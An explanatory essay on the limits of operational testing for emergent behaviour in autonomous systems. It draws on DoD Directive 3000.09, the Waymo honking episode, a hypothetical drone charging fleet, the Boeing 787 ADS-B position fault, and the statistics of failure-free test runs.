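# Can operational testing show that an autonomous system is free of unwanted emergent behaviour?

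## What operational tests are, and why emergent behaviour is hard to rule out

An operational test is a trial of a complete system, with typical users, under conditions meant to resemble real use. Armed forces test aircraft, ships and weapons this way before issuing them to units, and decide whether to put a system into service based partly on the results. With older equipment, a human operator was there to cope with whatever the designers had not foreseen. In an autonomous system, software does part of that work, and it may respond in ways that nobody designed or wanted. Evaluators have to judge how much they can learn about such behaviour from a limited number of realistic missions.

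### What counts as autonomous, and who runs the tests

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, define a system as autonomous if it can make its own decisions and act on them without human supervision or control. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree. For example, a robot may plan its own path while a remote controller sets the destination. They also distinguish the level of autonomy from its scope. One vacuum cleaner may only be able to cross a room and avoid the furniture, while another also schedules its cleaning around the people in the house.

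*AI, Robots, and Swarms* (Ilachinski, 2017), a study from the American research organisation CNA, distinguishes autonomous systems from automated ones by their need to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated before deployment. This matters for testing because a test plan consists of situations that somebody anticipated.

The two main kinds of testing are developmental and operational. Engineers run developmental tests while they are still building a system, mainly to find and fix faults, but also to judge whether the design is ready for harder trials. Operational tests come later, use the complete system, and inform the decision to field it.

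US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023 edition), assigns responsibilities for weapons with autonomous functions. The military services perform both developmental and operational tests, and a different office oversees each kind. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees and evaluates developmental testing to assess the risk of failures. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the standards for operational tests, approves the test plans of major programmes, and evaluates whether systems under that office's oversight have met the standards in realistic conditions.

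Three senior officials must also approve many new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, they check that adequate test plans exist. In the second, they check that testing has assessed the system under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. Some categories, such as supervised defences that protect bases and ships against incoming attacks, are exempt from these reviews but must still be tested. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

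### The cars that honked at one another

A civilian case shows how unwanted behaviour can arise from parts that each work as designed. In July 2024, the driverless-taxi company Waymo was using a parking lot in San Francisco where its cars waited between rides. According to *Self-Driving Waymos Keep Honking At Each Other* (Kothari, 2024), the cars honk when they sense objects or other cars getting too close. This rule is sensible on a street, because a driver who reverses without looking hears the horn and stops.

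Unlike on a street, the cars in the lot were surrounded by other Waymos. Footage described in Futurism's *Incessant Honking* shows several of them trying to get past others that are pulling into a parking space, while more cars try to pull out and traffic slows. The rule and the footage suggest that when a car backs out of its space, a passing car gets close enough to honk. The horn has no effect because the reversing car has no driver to react to it. The delay also brings more cars up close behind, where the same rule applies to them. Each car does what it would have done on a street, and together they end up honking repeatedly at four in the morning. Some of this is inference, since Waymo told the press that it had identified the cause but did not say what it was.

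Waymo's driverless cars began honking on 28 July, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. Randol White, who lived next door to where they parked, had at first welcomed them because they were quieter than the baseball crowds who used to park there. Two weeks later he told the Los Angeles Times (*Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking*, 2024) that they were often waking him in the middle of the night. NewsNation reported that the cars were still honking after engineers had updated the software at least twice.

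To catch this, a test needed a group of cars with the same software in a tight space, with several of them manoeuvring at once. A single car driven alone for a million miles would not have produced the noise. The testers also needed to count noise as a failure, because a tester who scored only collisions could have heard it and still recorded a pass.

### Where emergence comes from

Emergent behaviour arises from interactions among parts, systems, people or surroundings and is not evident from the individual parts. The word "emergent" is often used loosely. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a guide for testers from the nonprofit Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), points out that it does not mean "unexpected" or "undesirable". Military commanders, for example, combine different forces because they hope the whole will achieve more than its parts, and this emergent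 behaviour is both expected and desirable. Testers should confirm that wanted emergent behaviour works and reduce the probability of emergent behaviour that is both unexpected and unwanted.

Porter and colleagues also give an example of a surprise that is not emergent. If a self-driving car cannot tell a road from a field and takes a "shortcut" through the corn, its designers have failed to consider part of the conditions in which it would operate. That fault lies in one car and would appear with that car alone. The honking in the parking lot meets the definition of emergent behaviour, even though it might also be put down to a design oversight, because it needs several cars, each changing the conditions that the others face. It is a mild case, since an engineer who had thought about a lot full of Waymos, each with a rule to honk at nearby cars, might well have predicted it. Behaviour can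 be emergent without being mysterious, as long as examining one part at a time would miss it.

Porter and colleagues sort emergence by where the interaction takes place, and the location makes a practical difference to the tester.

**Within a system**, a machine's own components affect one another. A new software module may connect directly to just one other component and still change everything downstream of it. This makes upgrades awkward, because a small change can remove a behaviour that the owners want if it depends on a delicate balance among modules. Testers then have to repeat old tests to check that nothing has broken. Porter and colleagues saw no clear way to do this robustly, cheaply and quickly, and doubted that testers could manage even two of the three.

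Emergent behaviour can arise **between systems** when one machine's actions create a situation that the developers of another never explored in training, even if the machines do not communicate or detect one another. The odd behaviour can then spread to a third machine that relies on the second. Porter and colleagues therefore predict that testing systems in pairs will not be enough, and that all the systems that would meet on a mission should be tested together. This is a heavy demand, because twenty kinds of system make 190 pairs but more than a million possible groups of two or more. A new system can also set off strange behaviour in an old one that passed its tests years earlier.

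Problems **between a system and people** may come from a confusing display, too much or too little trust, or workload. Supervisors perform badly when they have almost nothing to do or far too much. Porter and colleagues trace several disasters to poor design of this relationship, including the Boeing 737 Max 8 accidents and the collisions of US Navy destroyers in the Pacific. Testers do at least have fairly well-developed methods for these problems, though the department applies them inconsistently.

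Human operators also usually noticed when two pieces of military equipment got in each other's way, and worked around the problem, so testers could evaluate each system separately and leave the integration to training. Porter and colleagues argue that this stops working once machines replace the operators. The Waymo lot fits their argument rather well, because human taxi drivers in the same jam would have waved each other through.

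### How many situations there are

The state space of a system is the set of all combinations of internal conditions and surroundings that it could be in. Even a crude description of it grows very fast. Suppose that a tester picks out ten conditions, such as light, rain, wind, road surface, traffic, battery charge and the quality of the satellite signal, and allows just five settings for each. The number of combinations is five multiplied by itself ten times:

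5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

Testing every combination for one hour each, around the clock, would take about 1,115 years. A thousand hours of testing would cover roughly one combination in ten thousand. Adding an eleventh condition, also with five settings, would raise the total to more than 5,500 years.

These figures understate the testing needed in at least two ways. Real conditions such as wind speed vary continuously, so five settings leave out most of what could happen. The figures also don't account for order. If a system's behaviour depends on the previous situation as well as the present one, the tester needs to cover pairs of successive combinations, and there are about 95 trillion pairs.

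Simulation helps, but less than one might hope. A simulator that ran a thousand times faster than real time would cut 1,115 years to a little over one, but adding two more conditions would raise that to about 28. Simulators also have to give up realism to run faster. Porter and colleagues report that a high-priority military programme told them its detailed simulations ran slower than real time on the computers it had.

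Most of these combinations are redundant, and testing is feasible only because testers can skip them. If wind makes no difference to how a car handles a parked van, nobody needs to test the van at five wind speeds. But to drop a combination, testers must know that its conditions do not interact, and emergent behaviour comes from interactions, often ones that nobody knew about. Skipping combinations is therefore least reliable for emergent behaviour, which is the behaviour that causes the most worry.

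### One sighting and any number of quiet nights

Observing a behaviour once proves that it can occur, as when a single night's video showed Waymo's cars honking at one another in a parking lot. No number of quiet nights beforehand could have ruled that behaviour out, because the claim that a behaviour doesn't exist covers every situation in the state space, and a sample leaves most of them unexamined.

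Very small systems are an exception because a tester can try every setting. A device with three on-off switches and no memory, for example, has only eight. But testing each setting once is conclusive only if the device always responds to the same setting in the same way. Many autonomous systems do not, either because their software includes an element of chance or because some unrecorded condition has changed between trials. For these systems, testing every combination once would still not prove that unwanted behaviour is absent.

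It does not follow that tests reveal nothing about absence, because people who call a behaviour absent may mean quite different things by it.

They may mean that it is impossible under any combination of conditions. Suppose Waymo had installed a switch that cut power to the horn whenever a car was inside the lot. It would then be fair to claim that honking there was impossible, but the claim would rest mainly on an argument about the wiring. Listening at night would check that the switch worked.

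They may instead mean that the behaviour is rarer than a stated rate, such as one night in a thousand. Tests can support this claim if the tested nights resemble future nights. The lowest rate they can support depends on the number of nights tested.

Or they may mean that a serious search failed to find it. Engineers might fill the lot, send cars in and out at awkward moments, block the exits, and hear nothing. The strength of the claim depends on what they tried and whether they would have recognised the behaviour. Such a search may well find a fault sooner than ordinary use would. But it does not by itself show how often the behaviour would occur in service, because the engineers deliberately chose conditions that are less common there.

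Operational tests can therefore contribute to a claim about how often unwanted emergent behaviour occurs, or about whether a search found any. They cannot show that such behaviour is impossible in a system with a large state space. "Free of unwanted emergent behaviour" sounds like a claim of impossibility, so a decision-maker should find out which of these claims the evidence supports.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

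The Pentagon has had a written requirement on emergent behaviour since it first issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. The original wording, quoted by Ilachinski, required weapon systems to undergo rigorous hardware and software testing, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior" that might result from the effects of complex operational environments. The 2023 edition keeps the phrase about emergent behaviour but drops the explanation about environments.

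The phrase is slightly puzzling, because nobody can write a test for a behaviour that nobody has anticipated. The analysis presumably consists of provoking surprises, spotting them in the data and explaining them. The 2023 glossary defines "failure" and "operating state" but not "emergent behavior", which leaves much to each programme's judgement.

The directive's glossary defines minimising failures as reducing the probability and consequences of unintended engagements "to acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission. (An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target.) The directive does not require proof that unwanted behaviour is absent. Its standard is closest to a claim about a rate, although it gives no number and makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing the work of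 setting thresholds.

Before fielding, the reviewing officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in later operations. This requirement suggests that the Department of Defense does not expect testing to catch all such behaviour.

Even this more modest standard was beyond the test methods of the time, in Ilachinski's judgement. He gave four reasons in 2017:

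- The state space is too large for an exhaustive search.
- The physical environment multiplies it further, because testers have to examine the system in interaction with surroundings that keep changing.
- Complex adaptive systems can produce novel behaviour unpredictably, and existing practice lacked the fidelity to deal with it.
- Operators' trust develops through use, whereas existing practice tested systems in closed, scripted settings.

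He added that a system that learns from experience cannot be certified permanently and needs periodic retesting, at intervals that depend on its history.

Here he argues from the nature of the systems and the methods rather than from an audit of particular test programmes, so we can't tell from his argument how far any one programme fell short. Still, Porter and colleagues, writing three years later from inside the testing community, found little theory about what makes emergent behaviour more or less likely. They recommended a regular joint exercise in which autonomous systems from different services would operate together while testers watched for aberrant behaviour. David Tate and colleagues, also at IDA, had already proposed in 2016 that fielding decisions draw on evidence from the whole of development.

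A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Anyone who judges a test record against the directive will have to check which edition applied. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary to ask how the department would limit the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding or "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation" (Gallego, 2026).

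In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law and specify criteria for testing. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the draft would also create a repository for data on system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Testers could then learn from surprises outside their own trials. The draft would make the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation responsible for ensuring that the weapons work as anticipated in realistic conditions. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year proposed cutting that office's funding by two-thirds.

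## Stating what must not happen, and how a tester would recognise it

A tester asked to check whether a system has "no unwanted emergent behaviour" does not know what to look for. The phrase does not specify a behaviour, so two people could watch the same trial and disagree about whether anything went wrong. It sets no operating conditions, so a failure in a gale counts as much as one in calm weather. It also requires that unwanted behaviour never occur, which a sample of trials cannot establish.

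Before testing starts, someone has to replace the phrase "unwanted emergent behaviour" with narrower statements. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) calls such a statement a dependability claim and defines it as a desired property of the system's behaviour, together with the operational contexts in which it must hold. Where behaviour varies from one trial to the next, the claim also needs a tolerated failure rate, because otherwise nobody can say how many failures are too many.

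### Ten drones and four charging pads

An imaginary base uses ten drones to patrol its fence at night. They share four charging pads, and each drone follows the same rule, which is to fly to the nearest empty pad when its battery falls to 30 per cent. A drone on its own could follow this rule for years without trouble. With ten drones, two batteries may run low within seconds of each other, and both drones may head for the same empty pad while following the rule correctly.

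The base commander wants an assurance that the drones will not "converge on the same pad". This could mean that two drones must not choose the same pad, fly towards it together, hover close to each other above it, or touch. Choosing the same pad may be harmless if one drone soon turns away, while a tester who waits for them to touch is waiting for a crash. A testable version might read:

> With ten drones, four working pads and wind below 10 metres per second, two drones will be lower than five metres and within three metres of the centre of the same pad on no more than one night in a thousand.

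Somebody has to justify each of these numbers. The three metres might come from the width of the rotors plus the likely error in the drones' positions. The rate also needs a unit, because "one in a thousand" could refer to nights or to landings. If each drone charges six times a night, the fleet makes 60 landings, so one bad night in a thousand is roughly one bad landing in 60,000. A limit of one bad landing in a thousand would allow about 60 times as many.

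The conditions cover the state of the equipment as well as the weather. David Scheidt and Christine Piatko, who wrote the appendix on requirements in the companion volume to Tate and colleagues, use a self-driving lorry as their example. They replace "Can only operate if no flat tires" with a pressure range of 50 to 60 pounds per square inch for each tyre, and "Stops at red lights" with stopping within *n* metres of the light or the painted line. They don't specify *n*, which is reasonable in an illustration, but on a real programme much of the argument would be about its value.

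Testers should settle the conditions before the trials begin, because afterwards they may be tempted to excuse failures by deciding, for example, that the wind was too strong. Clear conditions also make it possible to license a system for some uses and not others. They help less when failures have no pattern. Scheidt and Piatko describe a system that works 90 per cent of the time and fails the rest for no discernible reason. No restriction on weather or equipment would remove those failures, so the decision would depend on whether users can accept that failure rate.

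A prohibition alone is also too easy to satisfy, since drones that never charge will never meet over a pad. Tate and colleagues cite a result in theoretical computer science that any dependability claim can be broken down into safety claims, about what will not happen, and liveness claims, about what must eventually happen. The base therefore needs a second claim, perhaps that every drone reaches a pad before its battery falls to 10 per cent. There is a trade-off between the two claims, because drones that approach the pads more cautiously will wait longer to charge.

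Both claims have to be tested with the whole fleet. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, similarly notes that "collision" may feature in the safety goal for an autonomous car but has no meaning for its brakes, steering or accelerator. "Converge" has no meaning for one drone, so even a complete set of tests on single drones would not measure it.

### The answer key, the grader and the score

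Once the claim is written, the tester needs a way to tell whether a given night met it. Software testers call any independent standard for judging behaviour an oracle. Tate and colleagues use "normative oracle" for a mechanism that assesses how desirable an observed behaviour is. They divide it into a standard (informally, "the answer key"), a method of comparing behaviour with the standard ("the grader"), and a way of expressing the result ("the score").

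For the drones, the answer key is the rule about three metres and five metres. It has to exist before anyone sees the results.

The grader might be a set of cameras on the ground that track every drone, with a program that measures each drone's distance from each pad. The cameras should be separate from the drones' own navigation. If a satellite-positioning error sends two drones to the same pad, the positions they report may be wrong in the same way, and a grader that relied on those reports could record a safe distance. The cameras also have to take pictures often enough. A drone flying at 10 metres per second crosses a six-metre circle in 0.6 seconds, so a system that took one picture a second could miss the crossing.

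Each night can be scored as a simple pass or fail, since the claim is about the proportion of bad nights, but more detail is worth keeping. Suppose that two fleets each pass a hundred nights, but in one of them a second drone came within 3.1 metres of an occupied pad on forty of those nights. The fleets have identical scores but are clearly not equally safe. Tate and colleagues make the general point that even a minor divergence from the standard can help with diagnosis when the system has passed the test overall.

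Judging an outcome afterwards is often much easier than specifying the right action beforehand. Tate and colleagues give the example of a vehicle in rough terrain. Choosing a good path may be difficult, but anyone can see that getting stuck is bad. Similarly, there are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 ways to assign four different pads to four of the ten drones, and the best choice depends on the batteries, the wind and which stretch of fence most needs watching. A tester can see that two drones were over one pad without working out the best assignment.

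Luck can hide a fault from a tester who judges only by outcomes. Katz, Hutchison and colleagues, in *Detecting Execution Anomalies As an Oracle for Autonomy Software Robustness*, describe a robot whose vision system fails to detect a pedestrian, but whose navigation system happens to have picked a route that avoids the person. A tester who scored only collisions would record a success. To catch the fault, the tester must also check the vision system's output. Tate and colleagues accordingly rate an oracle as more powerful if it can compare what the system did with what it ideally should have done.

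The companion volume sorts oracles by the level of behaviour they assess. The lowest level covers engineering quantities such as the voltage on a circuit, and the highest covers mission results such as a safe landing. Engineers already know how to check both, but behaviour in between is harder to check. Tate and colleagues give the example of "good driving", which includes whether a car hesitates too long at a stop sign, chooses too many left turns at busy times, or brakes in a way that makes passengers uncomfortable. Judging such behaviour may need expert opinion, and few programmes write down standards for it. Tate and colleagues nevertheless expect this middle level to supply the most useful evidence. For the drones, it would include two machines repeatedly aiming for the same pad before one gives way at the last moment.

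### The Boeing 787 that jumped back on course

A good check can cause trouble if engineers build it into the product. Tate and colleagues illustrate this with the Boeing 787, an airliner that reports its position to air traffic controllers by radio, using a system called automatic dependent surveillance–broadcast (ADS-B).

On 1 July 2014, Canadian controllers saw a 787 apparently stray up to 70 kilometres from its planned track. When they called the crew, the crew said their instruments showed the aircraft on course. The symbol on the controllers' screens then jumped back to the planned route. FlightGlobal reports that Australian controllers saw much the same thing about four months later, and that the two agencies realised they shared the problem only when they met in December. By April 2015 the fault had affected 15 flights by seven aircraft, according to a message from the computer scientist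 Peter Ladkin (Ladkin (2016), in *Boeing 787 position flaw*).

The pilots were right. The aircraft's internal network carried latitude and longitude in data packets, and occasionally the two arrived in separate packets. *Why Boeing 787s are appearing to lose their way* (Runway Girl Network, 2015) quotes an international working group's explanation that the transponder function did not process a split position. Instead, it extrapolated from the last good position, at constant heading and speed, until latitude and longitude arrived together again.

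On a straight stretch this guess is nearly correct, so a test flown in a straight line could easily have missed the fault. After a turn, the broadcast position carries on in the old direction. If the aircraft turns 30 degrees at 900 kilometres an hour, the broadcast and true positions separate by nearly 8 kilometres a minute, so an error of 70 kilometres would take about nine minutes to build up.

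Tate and colleagues trace the failure to how a test became part of the design. The developers took an oracle that checked whether packet boundaries were correctly aligned and built it into a routine for handling misaligned packets. They set no standard for how the routine itself should behave and did not monitor it during testing, so they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover. The working group and Ladkin describe the same split packets but do not discuss Boeing's tests, so this part of the account rests on Tate and colleagues alone.

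The drones could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the engineers build the tester's three-metre rule into each drone, so that it backs away from an occupied pad and tries again. The fleet will probably pass the original test. But two drones might back away from each other repeatedly until their batteries run down, and the pad claim does not cover that. The new routine needs its own claim, for instance that a drone that backs away lands somewhere within two minutes, and its own measurements of how often and for how long it runs.

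People also disagreed about how much the 787 fault mattered. Boeing said it was "not a safety concern" because radar and other systems gave controllers the positions they needed. Canada barred 787s from the reduced separations it allowed other aircraft with ADS-B. Australia considered restricting them too, but accepted the risk of letting them fly with standard separations. In 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration ordered software checks on 787s, and new software where needed, because the aircraft could transmit incorrect positions and altitudes, which might lead to mid-air collisions. The order (Federal Register, 2018) does not say whether split packets were the cause. The tolerable error depends partly on what controllers use the broadcasts for, which is another reason to write the conditions into the claim.

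### Behaviour that nobody thought to forbid

In the cases so far, somebody knew what to prohibit. Rushby describes a harder case, in which engineers verify that a system has every property they required, but it fails in use because of another property they never considered. He calls this an unanticipated requirement. The engineers would have found the failure if they had tried to verify that property.

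The drones might fail in this way if they all start the evening fully charged. Their batteries run low at about the same time, so they go to recharge together. Four settle on the pads, the others wait nearby at a safe distance, and for half an hour no drone watches the fence. No two drones have met over a pad and every drone gets its charge in time, so both claims hold even though the patrol has failed. Rushby's examples of emergent misbehaviour include the same pattern in network routers, which become synchronised with one another.

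Testers have three main ways to catch such things: broad safety limits, human reviewers, and software that flags unusual behaviour.

**Broad safety limits**, which engineers also call invariants, are rules that must hold throughout every trial. For the drones, they might include a minimum distance between any two machines, a boundary that none may cross, and a minimum number on patrol. The last rule would catch the empty fence even if nobody had foreseen why the drones would leave it. But someone must still have thought of the rule, and limits don't detect odd behaviour that stays within them.

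A team from Carnegie Mellon University and the company Edge Case Research tested how much such rules add to the usual check for software crashes (Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues, *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems*). The team recorded the internal messages from a robot's normal runs, changed some of the values, and replayed the messages to see how the software responded. On an unmanned ground vehicle, the team found 22 of 27 bugs only by checking safety rules. Half of those 22 required more complicated rules, which involve the order of events or the state of the system.

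The results from that vehicle may overstate how well the method works, because it was the only one of the team's commercial and defence systems that came with a concrete safety specification. In the published table, 16 of the 48 bugs in the study's other eight systems are attributed to invariants. The total is rough, because the text and the table give different counts for some systems and the team had to estimate what counted as a separate bug in others. But every system had at least one safety rule violation that a crash check would have missed.

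Some of the rules were simple. ArduPilot, an open-source drone platform, exceeded its speed limit even in normal operation, because its speed in each of two directions was within the limit but its combined speed was not. For example, a drone moving at 8 metres per second north and 8 east is travelling at 11.3. Another robot could hit itself with its own arm. The testers reported this to the developers, who did not fix it, and the robot later damaged its gripper or tool beyond repair during use.

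**Human reviewers** can object to something that no written rule covers. A guard who watched the drones for one evening would probably ask why they had all gone to charge. But people are expensive, and they miss things. Ten drones make 45 pairs to watch, and a problem may last less than a second. What reviewers can see also depends on where they sit. The 787's pilots saw nothing odd, while the controllers could see the aircraft's position jump.

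Kjeldaas, Haugen and Syverud (2021), in *Challenges in Detecting Emergent Behavior in System Testing*, studied a defence and aerospace company that depended on manual analysis of its test data. They found that this strained staff and schedules, caused communication problems, and made it harder to detect emergent behaviour efficiently. They also found that behaviour arising from interactions between subsystems could be difficult to define in advance as acceptance criteria, so the company could not replace its analysts just by writing more rules.

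**Anomaly detection** is an attempt to automate the reviewer's sense that something looks odd. Katz and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the invariant study, ran robot software in simulation on ordinary inputs and recorded low-level facts about each run, such as how many instructions the processor executed and how often it wrote to memory. A program then grouped similar runs into clusters. To judge a new run *p*, the program calculated:

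score(*p*) = the smallest value, over all clusters *C*, of (distance from *p* to the centre of *C*) ÷ (average distance of *C*'s own members from that centre)

It flagged any run that scored above 1. Dividing by the average distance accounts for the fact that some kinds of normal operation vary more than others. A run that lies 6 units from the centre of a cluster scores 1.5 if the cluster's members average 4 units from it, but 0.75 if they average 8.

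Katz and colleagues tried three ways of recording the runs on their own research robot, BenchMark Bot, and on a commercial warehouse robot, Fetch. They compared the flagged runs with violations of hand-written safety rules, and included a plain crash check for reference.

| Method | BenchMark Bot: violations found | BenchMark Bot: false alarms | Fetch: violations found | Fetch: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
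| Processor time and memory use | 44% | 0% | 11% | 50% |
| Standard memory checker | 66% | 45% | 35% | 25% |
| Custom recorder | 100% | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Crash check only | 44% | 0% | 6% | 0% |

"False alarms" here means the share of flagged runs that broke none of the written rules. Some of those runs may have had real problems that the rules missed, and Katz and colleagues say people are very bad at writing complete and accurate sets of rules. On Fetch, the best detector found half of the violations, about eight times as many as the crash check. One likely reason it missed the rest is that the recorders tracked how the software ran but not the values of its data, so a robot could exceed its speed limit without the run looking unusual. The study used only one scenario for each robot, which is too few to predict how well the method would work elsewhere.

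Emergent behaviour creates two further difficulties for this approach. Each drone waiting for a pad is running its software normally, as was each Waymo honking in the parking lot, so a detector that examines one machine at a time may find nothing wrong. It would need measurements of the group, such as the number of drones on patrol. Kjeldaas and colleagues explored using whole-system data to detect a problem and data from individual parts to locate its cause.

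The detector also depends on which runs the engineers choose as normal. If the drones abandoned the fence every night while the engineers were collecting those runs, the detector would treat that as normal. A person still has to decide whether any new behaviour it flags is bad, because a fleet that found a better way to share the pads would also look unusual.

### Whether a finite set of tests could be enough

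In the companion volume's appendix on simulation, Don Davis and Don Strausberger see in the approach of Tate and colleagues the hypothesis that a finite set of tests should be possible if the requirements describe behaviour rather than the inner details of the software, and if testers put bounds on the environment. They say that a use case in the next section will explore this, but the appendix contains no such case. Near the end, they concede that there remains "the fundamental challenge of generating comprehensive evidence" that there are no undesirable outputs.

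The drone example supports part of the hypothesis, because the pad claim lets the tester ignore almost everything inside the software, and the limits on wind and equipment remove many situations. But many starting points remain. If the tester divides each battery's charge into 20 levels, ten drones can have 20¹⁰ combinations, or about ten trillion. If it doesn't matter which drone has which charge, the number falls to 20,030,010. Testing one combination a night would still take about 55,000 years. A simulator could run twenty million cases, but this count leaves out the drones' positions, the wind and the order of events.

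Testers would therefore still have to skip most cases. After testing a battery at 60 per cent, they can probably skip 61 safely, but they need to test 29 and 31 per cent separately because the drone's rule changes at 30. Engineers know about that threshold because they put it there, but interactions among ten drones may produce thresholds that nobody knows about. A list of tests based on the known thresholds would miss these.

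The hypothesis is much easier to defend for a claim about a rate, such as the pad claim, which the tester can check without trying every combination of batteries. But that claim covers only the behaviour it names, so the commander could not use a long record of drones keeping their distance over the pads to judge whether anyone was watching the fence.

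## How much a run of tests without failure shows

The base commander claims that two drones will meet over the same charging pad on no more than one night in a thousand. Suppose the fleet patrols for thirty nights and the cameras record no meeting. That is some evidence for the claim, but a much worse fleet, with meetings on one night in a hundred, would still have a 74 per cent chance of completing thirty nights without one.

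### From a clean run to a limit on the failure rate

Let *p* be the chance that a system fails in one trial. Its chance of passing that trial is 1 − *p* and, if the trials are independent, its chance of passing *n* trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester chooses a significance level, *a*, which is the largest chance they will accept of a bad system passing by luck. The usual choice is 5 per cent, which testers also describe as 95 per cent confidence. The test is long enough when

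(1 − *p*)ⁿ = *a*

Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

*n* = ln(*a*) / ln(1 − *p*)

To rule out a failure rate of 5 per cent, the tester needs ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4 trials, which rounds up to 59. Lower rates take far more:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The number of failure-free trials needed to rule out a given failure rate with 95% confidence is roughly 3 divided by that rate, because ln(0.05) is very close to −3. Ruling out a rate ten times lower therefore takes ten times as many trials.

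The same formula gives the highest failure rate that a run without failures cannot rule out, which is 1 − *a*^(1/*n*). For thirty missions this is 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or 9.5 per cent, so a system that completes all thirty without failure could still fail nearly one mission in ten. At that rate, units flying a thousand missions a year could expect about 95 failures a year.

To rule out a rate of one bad night in a thousand, the commander needs 2,995 clean nights, which is more than eight years of patrols. Counting landings instead of nights does not shorten the testing. At 60 landings a night, one bad night in a thousand is roughly one bad landing in 60,000. Ruling that out takes about 180,000 clean landings, which also take eight years.

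"95 per cent confidence" means that a system whose failure rate was at or above the limit would fail at least once in 95 or more of every 100 such runs of tests. It is often misread as a 95 per cent probability that the tested system's failure rate is below the limit. To work out that probability, the tester also needs to estimate how likely it was before testing that the rate was below the limit.

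Requiring a run without failures rejects many good systems. A system with a true failure rate of 1 per cent, a fifth of the 5 per cent limit, has a 45 per cent chance of failing at least once in 59 trials. If the tester allows one failure, the test grows to 93 trials and the chance of rejecting that system falls to 24 per cent. The tester has to decide this in advance, because extending the test only after a failure gives bad systems a second chance to pass.

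A single clean run is evidence against every kind of failure the graders would have recognised. If they would have noticed any of fifty kinds of misbehaviour, 299 clean nights put an upper bound of 1 per cent on the combined rate of all fifty.

### Even odds of another run as long

Bayesian statisticians start from a prior, which is a statement of how plausible each possible failure rate was before the test, and revise it in the light of the results. A tester who knows nothing might use a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 100 per cent as equally plausible. Averaged over all those rates, the chance of *k* clean trials is 1/(*k* + 1). The chance that a system with *n* clean trials behind it will pass *m* more is the chance of *n* + *m* clean trials divided by the chance of *n*:

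(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

After thirty clean missions, the chance that the next one is also clean is 31/32, or about 97 per cent. The chance that the next thirty are all clean is only 31/61, or about 51 per cent. A longer record does not improve these odds if the future period grows with it. For example, a system that has survived 2,995 nights has about an even chance of surviving 2,995 more.

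*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same result for systems that run continuously. If a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failure, an observer with no prior knowledge should estimate the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failure as *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). Such an observer would need to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds to another billion.

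An engineer could fairly object that a uniform prior assumes too little knowledge. It treats a drone that crashes on half its flights as no less plausible than one that crashes on one flight in a thousand, but a competent team would have noticed the first long before the formal tests. Littlewood and Strigini give a more general formula that allows for such knowledge. In its simplest version, an observer who begins with a median time to failure of *b* hours has a median of *b* + *t*₀ after *t*₀ hours without failure. To end with a median of a million hours after a thousand hours of testing, the observer has to begin with 999,000, so nearly all of the final confidence comes from what the observer believed before the test.

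The prior could come from the developer's record, but this gives limited support. If a company's methods have succeeded on all six of its previous products, and nothing else is known about them, the expected chance of success on the seventh is 7/8. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure similarity. Conservative Bayesian methods make the choice of prior less arbitrary, because the observer has to state only part of it.

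### Why one failure in a billion hours is out of reach

Civil aircraft regulators ask for less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is not unreasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over thirty years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

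Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to test a life-critical system in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, so its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. If one copy is tested, the expected wait for a single failure is 1,141,550 years. Testing ten copies at once, about as many as they thought a budget would usually allow, reduces the wait to 114,155 years, and testing ten thousand reduces it to 114 years. A good estimate would require more than one failure, so a proper test would take even longer.

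Butler and Finelli also considered speeding the tests up. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so a test that takes a tenth of a second per input runs no faster than real operation. If a system receives only one input an hour, and each still takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected test time for the same target falls to 31.7 years. At one input a day, it falls to 1.32 years. Faster testing might suit an emergency shutdown device that seldom has to act, but not a vehicle, which has to respond continuously. Butler and Finelli add that slower systems usually do more computing for each input, and that checking whether an answer is correct may take longer than producing it.

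Neither pair of researchers thought that reliability growth, the improvement that comes from finding and fixing faults, would close a gap of this size.

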